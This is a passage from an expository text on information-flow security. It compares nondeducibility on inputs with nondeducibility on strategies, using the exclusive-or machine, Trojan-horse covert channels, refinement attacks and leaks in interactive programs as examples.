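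### Who sends and who reads

In this attack, only the high-side agent follows a strategy, watching the display and choosing the inputs. The low reader types nothing and needs to know only the agreed code, which here is that the bits on the screen are the message. In the version by Cassez and colleagues, the low side has only one action, so it has nothing to choose. What a low user might gain by probing a system is a separate question.

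Gray and Syverson say explicitly that the sender they have in mind is a program. A person with access to secrets who wanted to leak them could "pass notes in the park" without using the machine. The danger comes from the software that people with access to secrets run, because developers prefer to verify only one central component and attach ordinary commercial products to it. Physical and software controls stop the high programs from contacting the low ones directly, so the central component is the only route between them.

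Gray and Syverson therefore assume that all the programs attached to the central component are Trojan horses that cooperate and know how the component works. Research on secure communication usually assumes the opposite, that trustworthy parties are talking across a network that an enemy may control. Under Gray and Syverson's assumptions, the same attacker can write both the sender and the low reader, so it would make little sense to rely on the reader not knowing the code.

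The sender can also be an honest person who doesn't know they are sending a message. Clark and Hunt give an example that they credit to David Sands. Alice enters her credit card number on a website that has assured her it never sends the number to Bob. The site then shows her a "special offer" code and invites her to enter it later for a discount. In the simplified version, the card number is a single bit *c*, and the site picks a random bit *k* and shows Alice *c* xor *k* as her code. When she enters a code, the site xors it with *k* and sends Bob the result.

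If Alice types the code as given, Bob receives *k* xor (*c* xor *k*), which is *c*. Say her card number is 1. If *k* is 0, her code is 1 and Bob receives 0 xor 1, which is 1. If *k* is 1, her code is 0 and Bob receives 1 xor 0, which is 1 again.

The site nevertheless satisfies nondeducibility on inputs. The definition allows for Alice typing something other than her code, so either output to Bob is compatible with all four combinations of card number and typed code. The site could even show Alice a valid proof. Gray and Syverson trust the central machine, but here it is the dishonest party. The strategy is to type back what the screen shows, which many people will do when a web page asks them to.

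### Two diagnoses

Cassez and colleagues trace the failure to an assumption in nondeducibility on inputs, that the low reader knows only how the machine works. To deduce the secret, the reader also uses the knowledge that the high side is following a particular strategy. A reader who didn't know the strategy would see 1011 on the screen and have no reason to think it anything but noise. The definition therefore suits a passive attacker, who watches from outside and tries to work out what the high side is doing, but not an attacker who has planted a Trojan horse inside.

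Halpern and O'Neill consider the definition sound but the model of the system flawed. The model assumes that a record of the high agent's inputs and outputs contains everything relevant about that agent. But a Trojan horse sending 1011 would enter 1101 when the machine displays 0110, and a user might also type 1101 for some unrelated reason. The two cases differ in a fact about the high side that the model cannot represent.

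Halpern and O'Neill fix this by making the strategy part of the high agent's state, so Sutherland's general definition can treat the strategy as the secret *h*. The grid for a single round then has one column for each of the four rules in the table above. In the column for "copy the displayed bit", the cell for a low view of 1 is empty, because that rule always puts 0 on the low screen. The machine therefore fails the definition, as it should. Applied this way, Sutherland's definition becomes nondeducibility on strategies, which is Wittbold and Johnson's repair.

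Separability is a simpler requirement that leaves out strategies and protects the high outputs too. It rejects the exclusive-or machine, because a high user who saw 0 and entered 0 knows that the low screen shows 0. But it also rejects Clark and Hunt's safe program, because the high user there learns what the low user saw, even though this flow from low to high is harmless. Protecting only the inputs accepts the exclusive-or machine, which leaks, so neither condition classifies both systems correctly. This supports Halpern and O'Neill's view that an analyst needs to consider how the high agent chooses its inputs, as well as which values pass through the machine.

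Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, take the same step in a formal language for reasoning about what agents know and what they can bring about. Most earlier such logics used strategies to generate runs without recording in the runs which strategy had produced them, so a formula could not refer to the strategy an agent was using. Huang and van der Meyden include every agent's strategy in the system's state. A formula can then treat the high side's strategy as a secret, as Halpern and O'Neill propose. It can also describe what the low side would know if it knew that strategy, which is the knowledge that Cassez and colleagues find missing.

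The diagnoses lead to the same conclusion about the exclusive-or machine, and the choice between them is partly a matter of convenience. Halpern and O'Neill's is the better account of Sutherland's definition, which never specified what a possible world contains. Only the usual instance of that definition, nondeducibility on inputs, fails. Their approach makes analysis harder, though, because a strategy is a fact about whoever uses the machine. The analyst can no longer work from a list of possible inputs and must consider every way a user might respond to the screen.

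Cassez and colleagues' diagnosis is more helpful for deciding whether the simpler definition will do. They consider it appropriate when the high side can be trusted not to communicate deliberately and is equally likely to behave in any of the ways open to it. Alice meets the first condition, since she doesn't intend to tell Bob anything, but not the second, because she is far more likely to type the code on her screen than any other. Good intentions on the high side are therefore not enough to make nondeducibility on inputs safe when what users type depends on what the machine has shown them.

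## What does nondeducibility on strategies add?

Wittbold and Johnson's fix compares the rules the high side uses to choose its inputs, whereas the earlier definition compared the inputs themselves. Cassez and colleagues state the fix in a convenient form, for machines that have a shared clock and accept any input at any time.

### Strategies and the runs they allow

The high view is everything the high side has seen and entered so far, in order, and is the counterpart of the low view. A high strategy is a function π that assigns one high input to each possible high view. A run is *consistent* with π if the high input at every tick is the one π assigns to the high view up to that point.

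The strategy π depends only on the high view, so it gives the same next high input in any two runs that have looked the same to the high side so far. It therefore can't use a bit hidden from the high side. A strategy also covers the whole run, so a Trojan horse that changes its plan halfway through because of something on the screen is still following a single strategy. Many runs are usually consistent with π, because it doesn't fix the low inputs or the machine's unpredictable choices.

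Let *V*(π) be the set of low views that occur in runs consistent with π. A machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies if

*V*(π₁) = *V*(π₂) for all high strategies π₁ and π₂.

Nondeducibility on strategies blocks messages even though the model doesn't represent them. The behavior of a Trojan horse that has read a secret file depends on the file's contents, so different contents mean different strategies. If all strategies allow the same low views, anything the low user sees could also have appeared with different file contents.

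There is an equivalent form that is easier to use. Let *V* be the set of all low views that the machine can produce. Then the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies exactly when

*V*(π) = *V* for every high strategy π.

If every *V*(π) equals *V*, they all equal one another. Conversely, suppose all the sets *V*(π) are equal, and take any possible low view *v*, which occurs in some run *r*. Let π₁ be the blind strategy that enters at each tick whatever the high side entered at that tick in *r*. Then *r* is consistent with π₁, so *v* belongs to *V*(π₁) and therefore to every *V*(π). No *V*(π) can contain anything outside *V*, so each one equals *V*.

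Nondeducibility on strategies means that, whatever view the low side has, "no strategy is excluded from being used" by the high side, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) puts it. To show that a machine fails, an analyst therefore needs only one strategy and one possible low view that never occurs under it. Cassez and colleagues say that such a strategy *excludes* the view.

### Two strategies on the exclusive-or machine

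On the exclusive-or machine, the high user sees a random bit and then enters another bit, and the low user sees the exclusive-or of the two. In Cassez and colleagues' one-bit version, the low side's only action is 0, and it sees 0 until the last step. A low view that lists, in order, what the low side sees and does is therefore either 00000 or 00001.

The strategy "copy the displayed bit" always produces the view 00000, and the strategy "enter the opposite of the displayed bit" always produces 00001. Because 00001 is possible under the second strategy but not the first, the machine fails nondeducibility on strategies. Under the equivalent form of the definition, the copying strategy is enough to show this, because it excludes 00001, which the machine can produce.

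The dishonest website from the previous section fails in the same way. It sends Bob a customer's one-bit card number when she types back her discount code. If her strategy is to enter 1 as the card number and then type back the code, Bob can only receive 1, whereas if she enters 0 instead, he can only receive 0.

The number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. In four rounds of the exclusive-or machine, the high user may face 2 possible displays in round one, 4 sequences of displays by round two, 8 by round three and 16 by round four. That makes 30 situations, each with a free choice of input, so there are 2³⁰ strategies, or just over a billion, of which only 16 are blind.

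A strategy on this machine excludes a low view exactly when it lets the bit now on the screen affect the next input. Using only older bits doesn't exclude any low view. A rule such as "repeat the bit from the round before" isn't blind, but the current bit still scrambles the input, so every low view remains possible. Now suppose that a strategy first uses the current bit after some sequence of displays. Someone who knows the strategy can work out every earlier displayed bit from the low screen, so only that sequence fits what the low user has seen. The strategy then either copies or reverses the current bit, which fixes the next low bit and excludes the other value. Of the billion or so strategies for four rounds, 2¹⁵, or 32,768, never use the current bit, and all the others exclude at least one low view.

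### Blind strategies and coin tosses

Any machine that satisfies nondeducibility on strategies also satisfies nondeducibility on inputs. Take a possible low view *v* that lasts *n* ticks and any list α of *n* high inputs. Let π be the blind strategy that enters α in order. By the equivalent form, *v* belongs to *V*(π), so some run consistent with π has the low view *v*. The high inputs in that run are α, because π enters nothing else. Since *v* and α were arbitrary, every possible low view is compatible with every list of high inputs of the same length.

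The converse fails because the exclusive-or machine satisfies nondeducibility on inputs but not nondeducibility on strategies. The proof also shows that nondeducibility on inputs is nondeducibility on strategies restricted to blind strategies. For four rounds of the exclusive-or machine, this restriction means testing only 16 strategies out of a billion, and all 16 are harmless.

So far each strategy has given exactly one input for each high view. A Trojan horse could toss coins as well, but allowing for this doesn't change the definition. Suppose that a strategy ρ gives a set of permitted inputs for each high view, and the high side may enter any of them. Pick one input from each set, and the result is an ordinary strategy π. Every run consistent with π is also consistent with ρ, so

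*V*(π) ⊆ *V*(ρ) ⊆ *V*.

If the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, *V*(π) equals *V*, and so does *V*(ρ), which lies between them. Choosing a strategy at random before the run starts makes no difference either, because the possible low views are then those of all the candidate strategies combined. As Cassez and colleagues note, the more choices a strategy leaves open, the more low views are compatible with it. To send a message, a user needs to exclude low views, and coin tosses can only add them. This argument concerns only which views are possible, so it doesn't rule out signals that change how likely they are.

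### Showing the bit too late

The exclusive-or machine becomes safe if it displays the random bit after the high user's input instead of before. With the formal definition, we can prove that this works against every strategy.

Let *y*ₖ be the random bit in round *k* and *a*ₖ the high input. When the high user chooses *a*ₖ, the high view contains only the bits and inputs of earlier rounds. Take any strategy π and any low view *l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₙ. The strategy gives *a*₁ before the high user has seen anything. Suppose that the machine's bit is

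*y*₁ = *l*₁ xor *a*₁.

Then the low user sees *l*₁, as required. The machine displays *y*₁, and π gives *a*₂. Suppose the next bit is *l*₂ xor *a*₂, and each later bit is chosen in the same way. The machine can draw any sequence of bits, so this run is possible, and it is consistent with π by construction.

For example, let the strategy be "enter 0 first, then always repeat the last bit displayed", and let the low view be 1011.

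| Round | Low view to produce | High input | Random bit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This construction is circular on the original machine, where *a*ₖ may depend on *y*ₖ, so the analyst can't find the input before choosing a bit to suit it. If the strategy copies the displayed bit, no choice of *y*ₖ produces a 1.

A machine that never displays the bit is also safe, because the high user learns nothing unpredictable. Each strategy that gives one input at a time then amounts to a list fixed in advance, and the fixed lists were already harmless. Machines of this kind leak only if the high user sees the bit in time to use it in choosing an input. *Formal approaches to information hiding* explains Wittbold and Johnson's example this way.

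The result depends on when the high user sees the bit, not on when the machine draws it. A machine that prepared all its random bits before the first tick and kept them hidden would also pass. In *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers*, van der Meyden and Zhang (2013) prove something similar for machines where a scheduler decides whose turn it is. The scheduler can make its random choices in advance or at the moment of each decision, and each of their versions of the two kinds of nondeducibility gives the same result either way.

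A later definition, from *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2021), does depend on when the machine makes its unpredictable choices. For any low view, there must be a strategy for making those choices that produces the view whatever the high side enters, and the strategy can't use inputs that haven't arrived yet. The paper's motivating example is a scheduler that hands each input to one of two subprograms, one of which leaks when the input is odd and the other when it is even. Generalized noninterference accepts this system because it lets the analyst pick the subprogram after seeing all the inputs, although a real scheduler would have to guess.

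The repaired machine fails Beutner and Finkbeiner's test if it draws its bit before reading the input, because no single bit gives the desired result for both possible inputs. The test seems too strict for encryption, where a random key drawn early hides a message as well as one drawn late. It fits better where security depends on the machine making the right choice every time. Wittbold and Johnson's definition requires only that the high side be unable to prevent any low view.

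### The strategy as the secret

Halpern and O'Neill argue that nondeducibility on strategies is Sutherland's definition with the strategy included in the high agent's state. A world in the older model is a run, described by its inputs and outputs, while a world in theirs is a run together with a high strategy consistent with it, so one run may appear in several worlds. One round of the exclusive-or machine has four runs, since the displayed bit and the high input can each be 0 or 1. Each run is consistent with two of the four possible strategies. For instance, entering 0 after seeing 0 fits both "always enter 0" and "copy". That gives eight worlds, which fill the grid as follows.

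| Low user sees | Always enter 0 | Always enter 1 | Copy | Enter the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | displayed bit 0 | displayed bit 1 | displayed bit 0 or 1 | none |
| 1 | displayed bit 1 | displayed bit 0 | none | displayed bit 0 or 1 |

Now let *g* be the low view and *h* the strategy. Sutherland's condition then requires that, for every possible low view *v* and every strategy π, some world has both. Each world's run is consistent with its strategy, so some run consistent with π must have the low view *v*. This is the equivalent form of nondeducibility on strategies. The machine fails it because of the two empty cells. On the repaired machine, the high user has to choose before seeing the bit, so the columns for "copy" and "enter the opposite" disappear, and every remaining cell contains a world.

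The match needs some care when runs never end. Halpern and O'Neill state nondeducibility on strategies for infinite runs, while their own definition of secrecy concerns what the low agent has seen by some finite time. They describe a system in which the high side enters either 0 forever or 1 forever, and the low user sees some number of 0s followed by 1s forever. The system also has one run in which the high side enters 0s forever and the low user sees 0s forever. A low user who could see that entire sequence would know that the high side was entering 0s. But at any finite time, a low user who has seen only 0s can't tell whether the high side is entering 0s or 1s. Halpern and O'Neill use the example for separability and generalized noninterference, but it works equally well for the strategies "always enter 0" and "always enter 1". They think it unreasonable to assume that a user can see an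 infinite run, and Cassez and colleagues avoid the problem by using only finite runs.

### Reasoning with someone else's strategy

Huang and van der Meyden's epistemic strategy logic also counts strategies as part of the system's state. They illustrate it with a small encryption system. A sender holds a secret bit *s*. An encryption agent sees *s* and a key bit *k*, and puts either *s* xor *k* or its complement on a public channel. The receiver knows *k* and sees the channel, while the attacker sees only the channel.

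If the encryption agent always sends *s* xor *k*, the receiver can recover *s* and the attacker learns nothing about it. But the agent could send *s* xor *k* when *k* is 0 and the opposite bit when *k* is 1, so that the channel carries *s* itself. An attacker who allows for every possible strategy still can't deduce *s*, because the agent might be encrypting properly, but one who knows the agent is using this strategy can read *s* directly. Huang and van der Meyden compare the second attacker to one who has planted a virus in the system.

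Their logic expresses the difference with two operators. *K*_Lo φ means that φ is true at every moment that looks the same to the low agent as the present one. *D*_{Lo, σ(Cr)} φ means that φ is true at those of these moments at which the encryption agent, Cr, has the same strategy as now. The label σ(Cr) stands for Cr's strategy. The logic treats it like another agent whose information the low agent can pool with its own, although a strategy takes no actions.

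Nondeducibility on strategies then becomes the formula

*D*_∅ ∀*x* ¬*K*_Lo ¬*e*_σ(Hi)(*x*).

The variable *x* ranges over the system's possible states, and *e*_σ(Hi)(*x*) means that the high side's current strategy is the one it has in state *x*. *D*_∅ makes the rest of the formula apply at every moment of every run. The formula therefore requires that the low agent never be able to rule out any of the high side's possible strategies. Huang and van der Meyden's formula for ordinary nondeducibility is almost the same, but it has *e*_Hi(*x*) in place of *e*_σ(Hi)(*x*), so it protects the high side's local state instead of its strategy.

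The formula tests whether a low agent can rule out any of the high side's strategies, so the result depends on which strategies the analyst includes. Suppose that Cr, treated as the high side in the encryption system, could use only the proper strategy or the leaky one. The formula holds because both can put either bit on the channel, so the attacker can't rule out either strategy. Yet the leaky strategy reveals *s* to anyone who knows that Cr is using it. With the full range of strategies, the formula correctly fails. Cr sees both *s* and *k*, so it can choose to put 0 on the channel every time, and a low agent who sees 1 can rule that strategy out. An analyst who leaves out strategies that seem unlikely may therefore certify a system that a Trojan horse could use.

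Huang and van der Meyden also assume that agents reason and act only on what they currently observe, without remembering earlier observations. They say that perfect memory would suit security better but would make automatic checking of the logic impossible in general.

### A new idea of secrecy?

The resemblance between the two formulas supports Halpern and O'Neill's view that the repair applies Sutherland's idea to a fuller model. Balliu's *A Logic for Information Flow Analysis of Distributed Programs* similarly treats nondeducibility on strategies, separability, generalized noninterference and ordinary nondeducibility in one framework. In each case, the analyst states what an observer can see and what must stay protected, then asks what the observer can know.

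Nondeducibility on strategies fits Sutherland's scheme, but this is not much of an achievement, because any requirement that every value of one thing be compatible with every value of another will fit. The hard part was seeing that the high side's strategy should count as a secret. Nothing in Sutherland's definition suggests this, since a strategy is neither an input nor an output and the machine never handles it. Wittbold and Johnson discovered it by looking at how someone would attack the system.

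Nondeducibility on strategies is best understood as the old idea of secrecy with a better choice of secret, the high side's strategy instead of its inputs. This choice also makes nondeducibility agree with noninterference again. The two agree on deterministic machines with one user on each side, but nondeterminism can separate them. On the exclusive-or machine, the low user can deduce nothing about the high inputs, yet the high user controls the low screen. When strategies replace inputs, noninterference requires all strategies to allow the same low views, so that the high side makes no difference to what the low side may see. Nondeducibility requires every strategy to allow every possible low view, so that the low side can rule out no strategy. The short proof with blind strategies shows that these conditions are the same.

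That choice also lessens the symmetry problem that McLean raised. A strategy specifies how the high side would respond to whatever the low user might do, so it contains no record of what the low user actually did. If a machine copies each low command to a high audit file and does nothing else, no high strategy affects the low view, so the machine passes.

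## In which systems does it matter that users react to what they see?

Testing a machine against every strategy takes far more work than testing it against every fixed list of inputs. For many kinds of system, the extra work doesn't change the result, because the same machines satisfy both nondeducibility on inputs and nondeducibility on strategies. Whether the two properties are equivalent depends largely on whether the high side's reply can come too late and whether the machine makes choices that its users can't predict.

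### Systems without a shared clock

In an *asynchronous* system, agents can act at any time, and nobody can count the steps between actions. Van der Meyden and Zhang prove that the two definitions coincide on such systems. In their model, machines accept any action at any time, and a strategy may tell the high side to do nothing. The low view records what the low side does and sees, but not how long anything lasts.

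The proof uses silent runs, in which the high side never acts. Suppose a machine satisfies nondeducibility on inputs. Every possible low view is then compatible with every list of high actions, including the empty list, so each low view occurs in some silent run. A silent run is consistent with every strategy, because a strategy only limits which action the high side takes when it acts. No strategy therefore excludes any low view, so the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies.

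Conversely, suppose that no strategy excludes any low view. This includes the strategy "never do anything", so each low view occurs in some silent run. We can pair that view with any other list of high actions by adding the whole list at the end of the run, after the low side has seen everything in the view. These late actions can't change the low screen, because the low side would then see a change it hadn't caused, and no silent run could produce such a view.

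One example is an asynchronous relative of the exclusive-or machine. It holds a random bit *y* and a high entry *a*, which is 0 until the high user changes it. The high user may look at *y* or enter a new *a* at any moment. When the low user presses a key, the low screen shows *y* xor *a*, and the machine draws a new *y* and resets *a* to 0. A Trojan horse can put 0 on the low screen by looking at *y* and entering the same value for *a*. If *y* is 1, it enters 1, and the low user's next key press displays 1 xor 1, which is 0.

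| Order of events | *a* at the key press | Low user sees |
|---|---|---|
| high looks, high copies, low presses | 1 | 0 |
| high looks, low presses, high copies | 0 | 1 |

The Trojan horse follows the same strategy in both rows, but in the second it is too slow, so copying doesn't rule out a low view of 1. The machine therefore satisfies both definitions.

This machine is not safe, because a Trojan horse that usually replies in time transmits its message with a few errors.

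The definitions give the slow run full weight, however rarely it happens. The two tests agree here because both allow delay, so their agreement is little evidence that nondeducibility on inputs is a strong property.

Focardi and Gorrieri (1995), in *A Classification of Security Properties for Process Algebras*, had already found a very similar result in process algebra, a notation that describes both systems and their users as processes exchanging messages. Their counterpart of the strategy test is nondeducibility on compositions, which *NI generalization* restates as the requirement that connecting any high process to the system must not change what a low user sees. According to van der Meyden and Zhang, this property coincides with a form of nondeducibility on inputs when the system is input-total.

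### Taking turns

On the original exclusive-or machine, the high reply always comes before the low output of the same round, so the Trojan horse is never too slow. Van der Meyden and Zhang show in their paper on schedulers that the two definitions differ again on machines with a shared clock.

The asynchronous definitions don't suit such machines. Suppose the scheduler alternates between the two sides and starts with the high side. The high side must already have acted by the low user's first turn, so no low view from then on is compatible with silence. Every machine under this scheduler would fail the asynchronous test, even one with a blank low screen. Van der Meyden and Zhang therefore allow for what the low user can work out from the schedule, such as how many actions the high side has taken. With that allowance, a machine can satisfy nondeducibility on inputs without having any silent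 runs, and the proof of equivalence no longer works.

Some researchers consider an asynchronous model appropriate for distributed systems, but van der Meyden and Zhang point out that it gives the attacker rather weak powers. Many real attacks use timing, often because two programs compete for the same processor or memory. The equivalence that holds in asynchronous models is therefore a poor reason to leave strategies out of the analysis when programs share a machine.

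### Programs that wait for a reply

Strategies can matter even without a clock. In the programming language that O'Neill and colleagues study, users see the messages on their own channels but not the time between them. The exclusive-or program still leaks. It waits at "read *a* from high" until the reply arrives, and O'Neill and colleagues assume that every requested input eventually does, so a slow Trojan horse delays the low output but still controls it. If the high user could refuse to reply, the program would fail nondeducibility on inputs too, since any low output would show that the high user had replied.

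Most earlier security conditions for programming languages assumed that a program receives all its inputs as the starting values of variables and delivers its results at the end. A login that sends the user a challenge doesn't fit this pattern, because the user has to see the challenge before working out the response. These conditions protect only secret starting values, so the exclusive-or program, which has none, satisfies them.

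O'Neill and colleagues instead give each user a strategy and compare pairs of executions. Let ω be a *joint strategy*, which consists of one strategy for the high user and one for the low user. A program is secure if, from any starting values,

for all ω and ω′ with the same low strategy, and every trace *t* possible under ω, some trace *t′* possible under ω′ has the same low events as *t*.

In other words, replacing the high strategy must not remove any sequence of low events. This is nondeducibility on strategies with the low user's behavior held fixed. It also catches leaks through programs that hang:

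```
read x from high
if x = 0 then loop forever
show 1 to low
```

The low user can see a 1 if the high strategy is to enter 1, but never sees anything if it is to enter 0, so the program fails the condition. The condition doesn't protect the starting values. A program that shows the low user the starting value of *x* passes, because the high user had no control over that value.

### Choices that someone settles later

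A machine can satisfy nondeducibility on strategies because its unpredictable choices leave every low view possible. This protection can fail if "unpredictable" only means that the specification leaves a choice open. For example, the repaired exclusive-or machine, which shows the high user the random bit after the reply, is safe against every strategy. But an implementer who always sets the bit to 0 still follows the specification, and the low screen then shows every high input unchanged. In a *refinement attack* like this one, a system with a secure specification leaks because its implementation fixes a choice that the specification left open.

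To rule out such attacks, O'Neill and colleagues settle the choices in advance with a list of 0s and 1s, and require the program to be secure for every possible list. Using a single list for all the choices would create a new leak, as this program shows:

```
read x from high
if x = 0 then make a choice that has no effect
choose 0 or 1 and show it to low
```

Suppose the list begins 1, 0. If *x* is 0, the idle choice uses up the 1 and the low user sees 0. If *x* is 1, the program skips the idle choice and the low user sees 1. The number of choices has become a covert channel, so O'Neill and colleagues label each choice high or low and keep a separate list for each level. High choices then can't use up entries on the low list.

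Clark and Hunt object that the resulting condition rejects both the leaky exclusive-or program and the repaired one. Once the random bits are fixed, both programs show the low user the high input combined with a known bit. Clark and Hunt want to separate choices that a specification leaves open from noise that a programmer adds to hide information. For open choices, rejecting the repaired program is correct, because the implementation that always picks 0 leaks. For deliberate noise, O'Neill and colleagues provide a choice with stated probabilities and a separate condition for programs that use it. The objection therefore applies mainly to designers who rely on noise but can't say how likely each outcome is.

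The condition also misses some refinement attacks, including the one that O'Neill and colleagues use to introduce the problem:

```
read x from high
choose 0 or 1 and show it to low
```

An implementation that reads *x* when making the choice can leak *x*. But a list written before the program starts can't represent a choice that depends on *x*, so the program passes if the choice has a low label. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their lists can't depend on the values of variables, and leave a richer version to future work. McLean and Roscoe favored a stricter rule that the program must look deterministic to low users. That rule rejects this program, but it also rejects programs whose low outputs vary for harmless reasons.

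### Programs that make no choices

Clark and Hunt prove that strategies are unnecessary for testing whether a deterministic program is secure. It is enough to test it against *streams*. A stream is a list of inputs for one channel, fixed in advance. The user supplies the next item whenever the program asks for one. If a deterministic program is secure against all streams, it is also secure against all strategies, including randomized ones.

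The exclusive-or machine shows why. Suppose its bits are no longer random, and everybody knows that it will display 0110. A Trojan horse has to enter 1101 to send 1011, and it can calculate this before the machine starts. Only this list of inputs is now compatible with the low view 1011, so the machine also fails nondeducibility on inputs.

For the general proof, suppose a deterministic program is insecure against strategies. Then there are two joint strategies, *d* and *d′*, with the same low part, and a run *t* under *d* whose low events can't occur under *d′*. Clark and Hunt first show that *d* and *d′* need not involve coin tosses. They then build two sets of streams that reveal the same leak.

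1. Since neither the program nor *d* leaves anything open, only one run can unfold. Record its inputs on each channel. Feeding these lists back to the program reproduces the run, because the program makes the same requests and receives the same replies.
2. Record the high inputs from the run under *d′* in the same way, but combine them with the low inputs from step 1, since the low side must behave identically in both tests.
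3. As long as the low events in this second test match those of *t*, the low inputs are the ones that *d′* would have supplied, so the test follows the run under *d′*. That run can't produce all the low events of *t*, so the second test can't either.

The theorem is about finding leaks, and a Trojan horse may still gain some control by reacting to what a deterministic machine shows it. Suppose that a machine shows the high user a bit the low user has typed, reads the high user's reply, and shows the low user the exclusive-or of the two. Only a Trojan horse that reacts to the typed bit can choose which bit appears on the low user's screen. But the low user knows the typed bit and can recover the high user's reply whether or not the Trojan horse reacts, so a test with fixed lists of inputs finds the leak.

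The other users' behavior must also be deterministic. If a third user types the bit that the high user sees, and the analyst treats that user as a source of noise, the machine is unpredictable again and the original attack works.

Streams can also fail on a deterministic system if the property protects only some of a user's inputs. *A User Model for Information Erasure* (Del Tedesco and Sands, 2009) studies systems that must erase a secret, such as a credit card number, after using it. A system passes the test for erasure if changing the card number, while keeping the user's other inputs fixed, doesn't change the system's later behavior. The website that disguises a card number as a discount code can pass this test even if it uses a fixed key instead of a random bit. Its later behavior doesn't depend on the card number when the typed code is held fixed, but a customer who types the code shown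 on the screen gives the number back to the website.

If the site passed the decrypted number to an outsider, it would violate noninterference, because noninterference protects the typed code as well as the card number. Erasure lets later inputs have effects, so the user has to help. Del Tedesco and Sands require, among other things, that users treat anything the system shows them during the transaction as possibly containing the secret. They prove that a user who meets their requirements and an erasing system together achieve erasure.

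### Inputs that may never arrive

O'Neill and colleagues and Clark and Hunt all assume that users supply every input a program requests. Rafnsson, Hedin and Sabelfeld (2012), in *Securing interactive programs*, drop this assumption, because a program that is secure under it can still reveal whether an input arrived. The simplest case has two lines:

```
read h from high
show 0 to low
```

If an input always arrives, the low user always sees 0 and learns nothing. But if the high user may send nothing, the low user can infer from a 0 that a message came. That fact can itself be sensitive, for instance when the message records a visit to a health website. The asynchronous form of nondeducibility on inputs rejects this program because the low user cannot see 0 if the high user sends nothing.

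Several such programs together can leak a whole secret. In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld reproduce an example from the 2012 paper in which three programs run side by side. In this simplified version, every channel except the low screen is high.

```
Program A, forever:
    wait for a message on H1
    show 1 to low
    send a receipt on R1

Program B, forever:
    wait for a message on H0
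    show 0 to low
    send a receipt on R0

Program C:
    read h from high
    for each bit of h
        if it is 1, send 42 on H1 and wait for a receipt on R1
        if it is 0, send 42 on H0 and wait for a receipt on R0
```

If inputs always arrive, each program is secure by itself. A shows the low user an endless row of 1s, B shows an endless row of 0s, and C shows nothing. Run together, they print the secret, *h*. If *h* is 101, C sends a message to A, then B, then A again, and the low user reads 101. The receipts keep the bits in order. Every message contains 42, so only the choice of channel conveys the secret. Rafnsson's doctoral thesis, *Securing Interactive Systems* (2014), calls varied presence of input "a high-bandwidth channel in the concurrent setting".

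Rafnsson and colleagues respond by giving each channel one label for the content of its messages and another for their presence. No choice of labels lets all three programs pass. If the presence of messages on H1 is secret, A fails because it shows something to the low user only after a message arrives on H1. If their presence is public, C fails because whether it sends a message on H1 depends on a secret bit.

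Strategies aren't always needed to catch these leaks. For deterministic programs, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld use streams with blanks for when no input is available, and they cite Clark and Hunt's theorem in support. Clark and Hunt proved it only for users who always reply, but their proof idea seems to extend to users who don't, since a recorded list of inputs can include the waits.

A harder case is a program that keeps reading high messages for as long as any are waiting, and only then shows 0 to the low user. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld call this program the extortionist in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*. (Their printed code has the opposite exit condition, but their argument needs this one.) The 0 appears if the high user sends nothing, but a high user who never stops sending messages can delay it forever. Definitions based on finite runs can accept the program,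 because at any moment the 0 might still appear later. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld reject it by comparing infinite runs. Their stricter test makes sense if the low user knows roughly how long the program should take, although a model with a clock would represent that knowledge more directly.

### When a strategy adds power

For machines that have a shared clock and accept every input, nondeducibility on inputs implies nondeducibility on strategies if the high side's earlier inputs and the low view determine what the high side has seen before each choice. To see why, let *v* be any possible low view and π any strategy. The strategy gives a first input, which together with *v* determines what the high side sees before its second choice. The strategy then gives a second input, and continuing this way to the end produces a fixed list of inputs. By nondeducibility on inputs, some run has this list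 and the low view *v*. In that run the high side sees exactly what was calculated, so the run is consistent with π. No strategy therefore excludes *v*, as nondeducibility on strategies requires.

The repaired exclusive-or machine meets this condition. Before each reply, the high user has seen only earlier bits, and each of those can be computed from an earlier reply and the low output that went with it. The original machine doesn't meet it, because the high user sees the current bit before giving the reply needed to compute it.

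A strategy can therefore do something that no fixed list of inputs can do only if three conditions hold. First, before the high side chooses an input, it must see something that its own past inputs and the low view don't determine. Second, what it sees must combine with its next input to affect the low view, so a random bit that the machine shows to the high user and never uses again is harmless. Third, the low output must wait for the high side's reply, either because a clock enforces the order or because the program stops until the reply comes. Even when all three conditions hold, the machine may be safe if it mixes in another random bit that the high side doesn't see in time.

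## What can an outside observer gain by probing?

So far the low user has mostly just watched a screen. Many real observers can also press keys and send requests, and some machines give nothing away until somebody asks. As an illustration, here is a machine that takes a secret bit from the high user in each round and then a command from the low user:

```
repeat forever
    read a from high
    read q from low
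    if q = ask then show a to low, else show 0 to low
```

A low user who always sends "wait" sees a row of 0s, whatever the high user enters. A low user who sends "ask" sees the secret. The machine is safe against a passive observer, who only watches, and useless against an active one, who also chooses inputs. (Cassez and colleagues use "active" differently, for an attacker who has planted a Trojan horse on the high side.)

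This machine fails nondeducibility on inputs, as long as the analyst counts the views in which the low user asks. The low view "ask, then see 1" is possible, but it never occurs when the high user has entered 0. A low view includes the low user's own commands, so if a machine accepts any input, the definition covers everything a low user might try, including things no well-behaved user would do.

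As with the password check, leaving the low user's commands out of the view can hide a leak completely. Suppose the low user has only two commands: "ask", which shows *a*, and "invert", which shows the opposite of *a*. If the view omits the commands, any row of bits on the screen is compatible with any list of high inputs. But the low user knows which command produced each bit, and so can work out every secret bit.

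### Replaying the questions

A prober can also choose each input after seeing the responses to earlier ones. A low strategy λ describes this by giving the next low input as a function of the low view so far. Any leak that an adaptive prober can find also shows up under some fixed list of low inputs. Low strategies therefore require no further repair to the definition, unlike high strategies, which broke nondeducibility on inputs.

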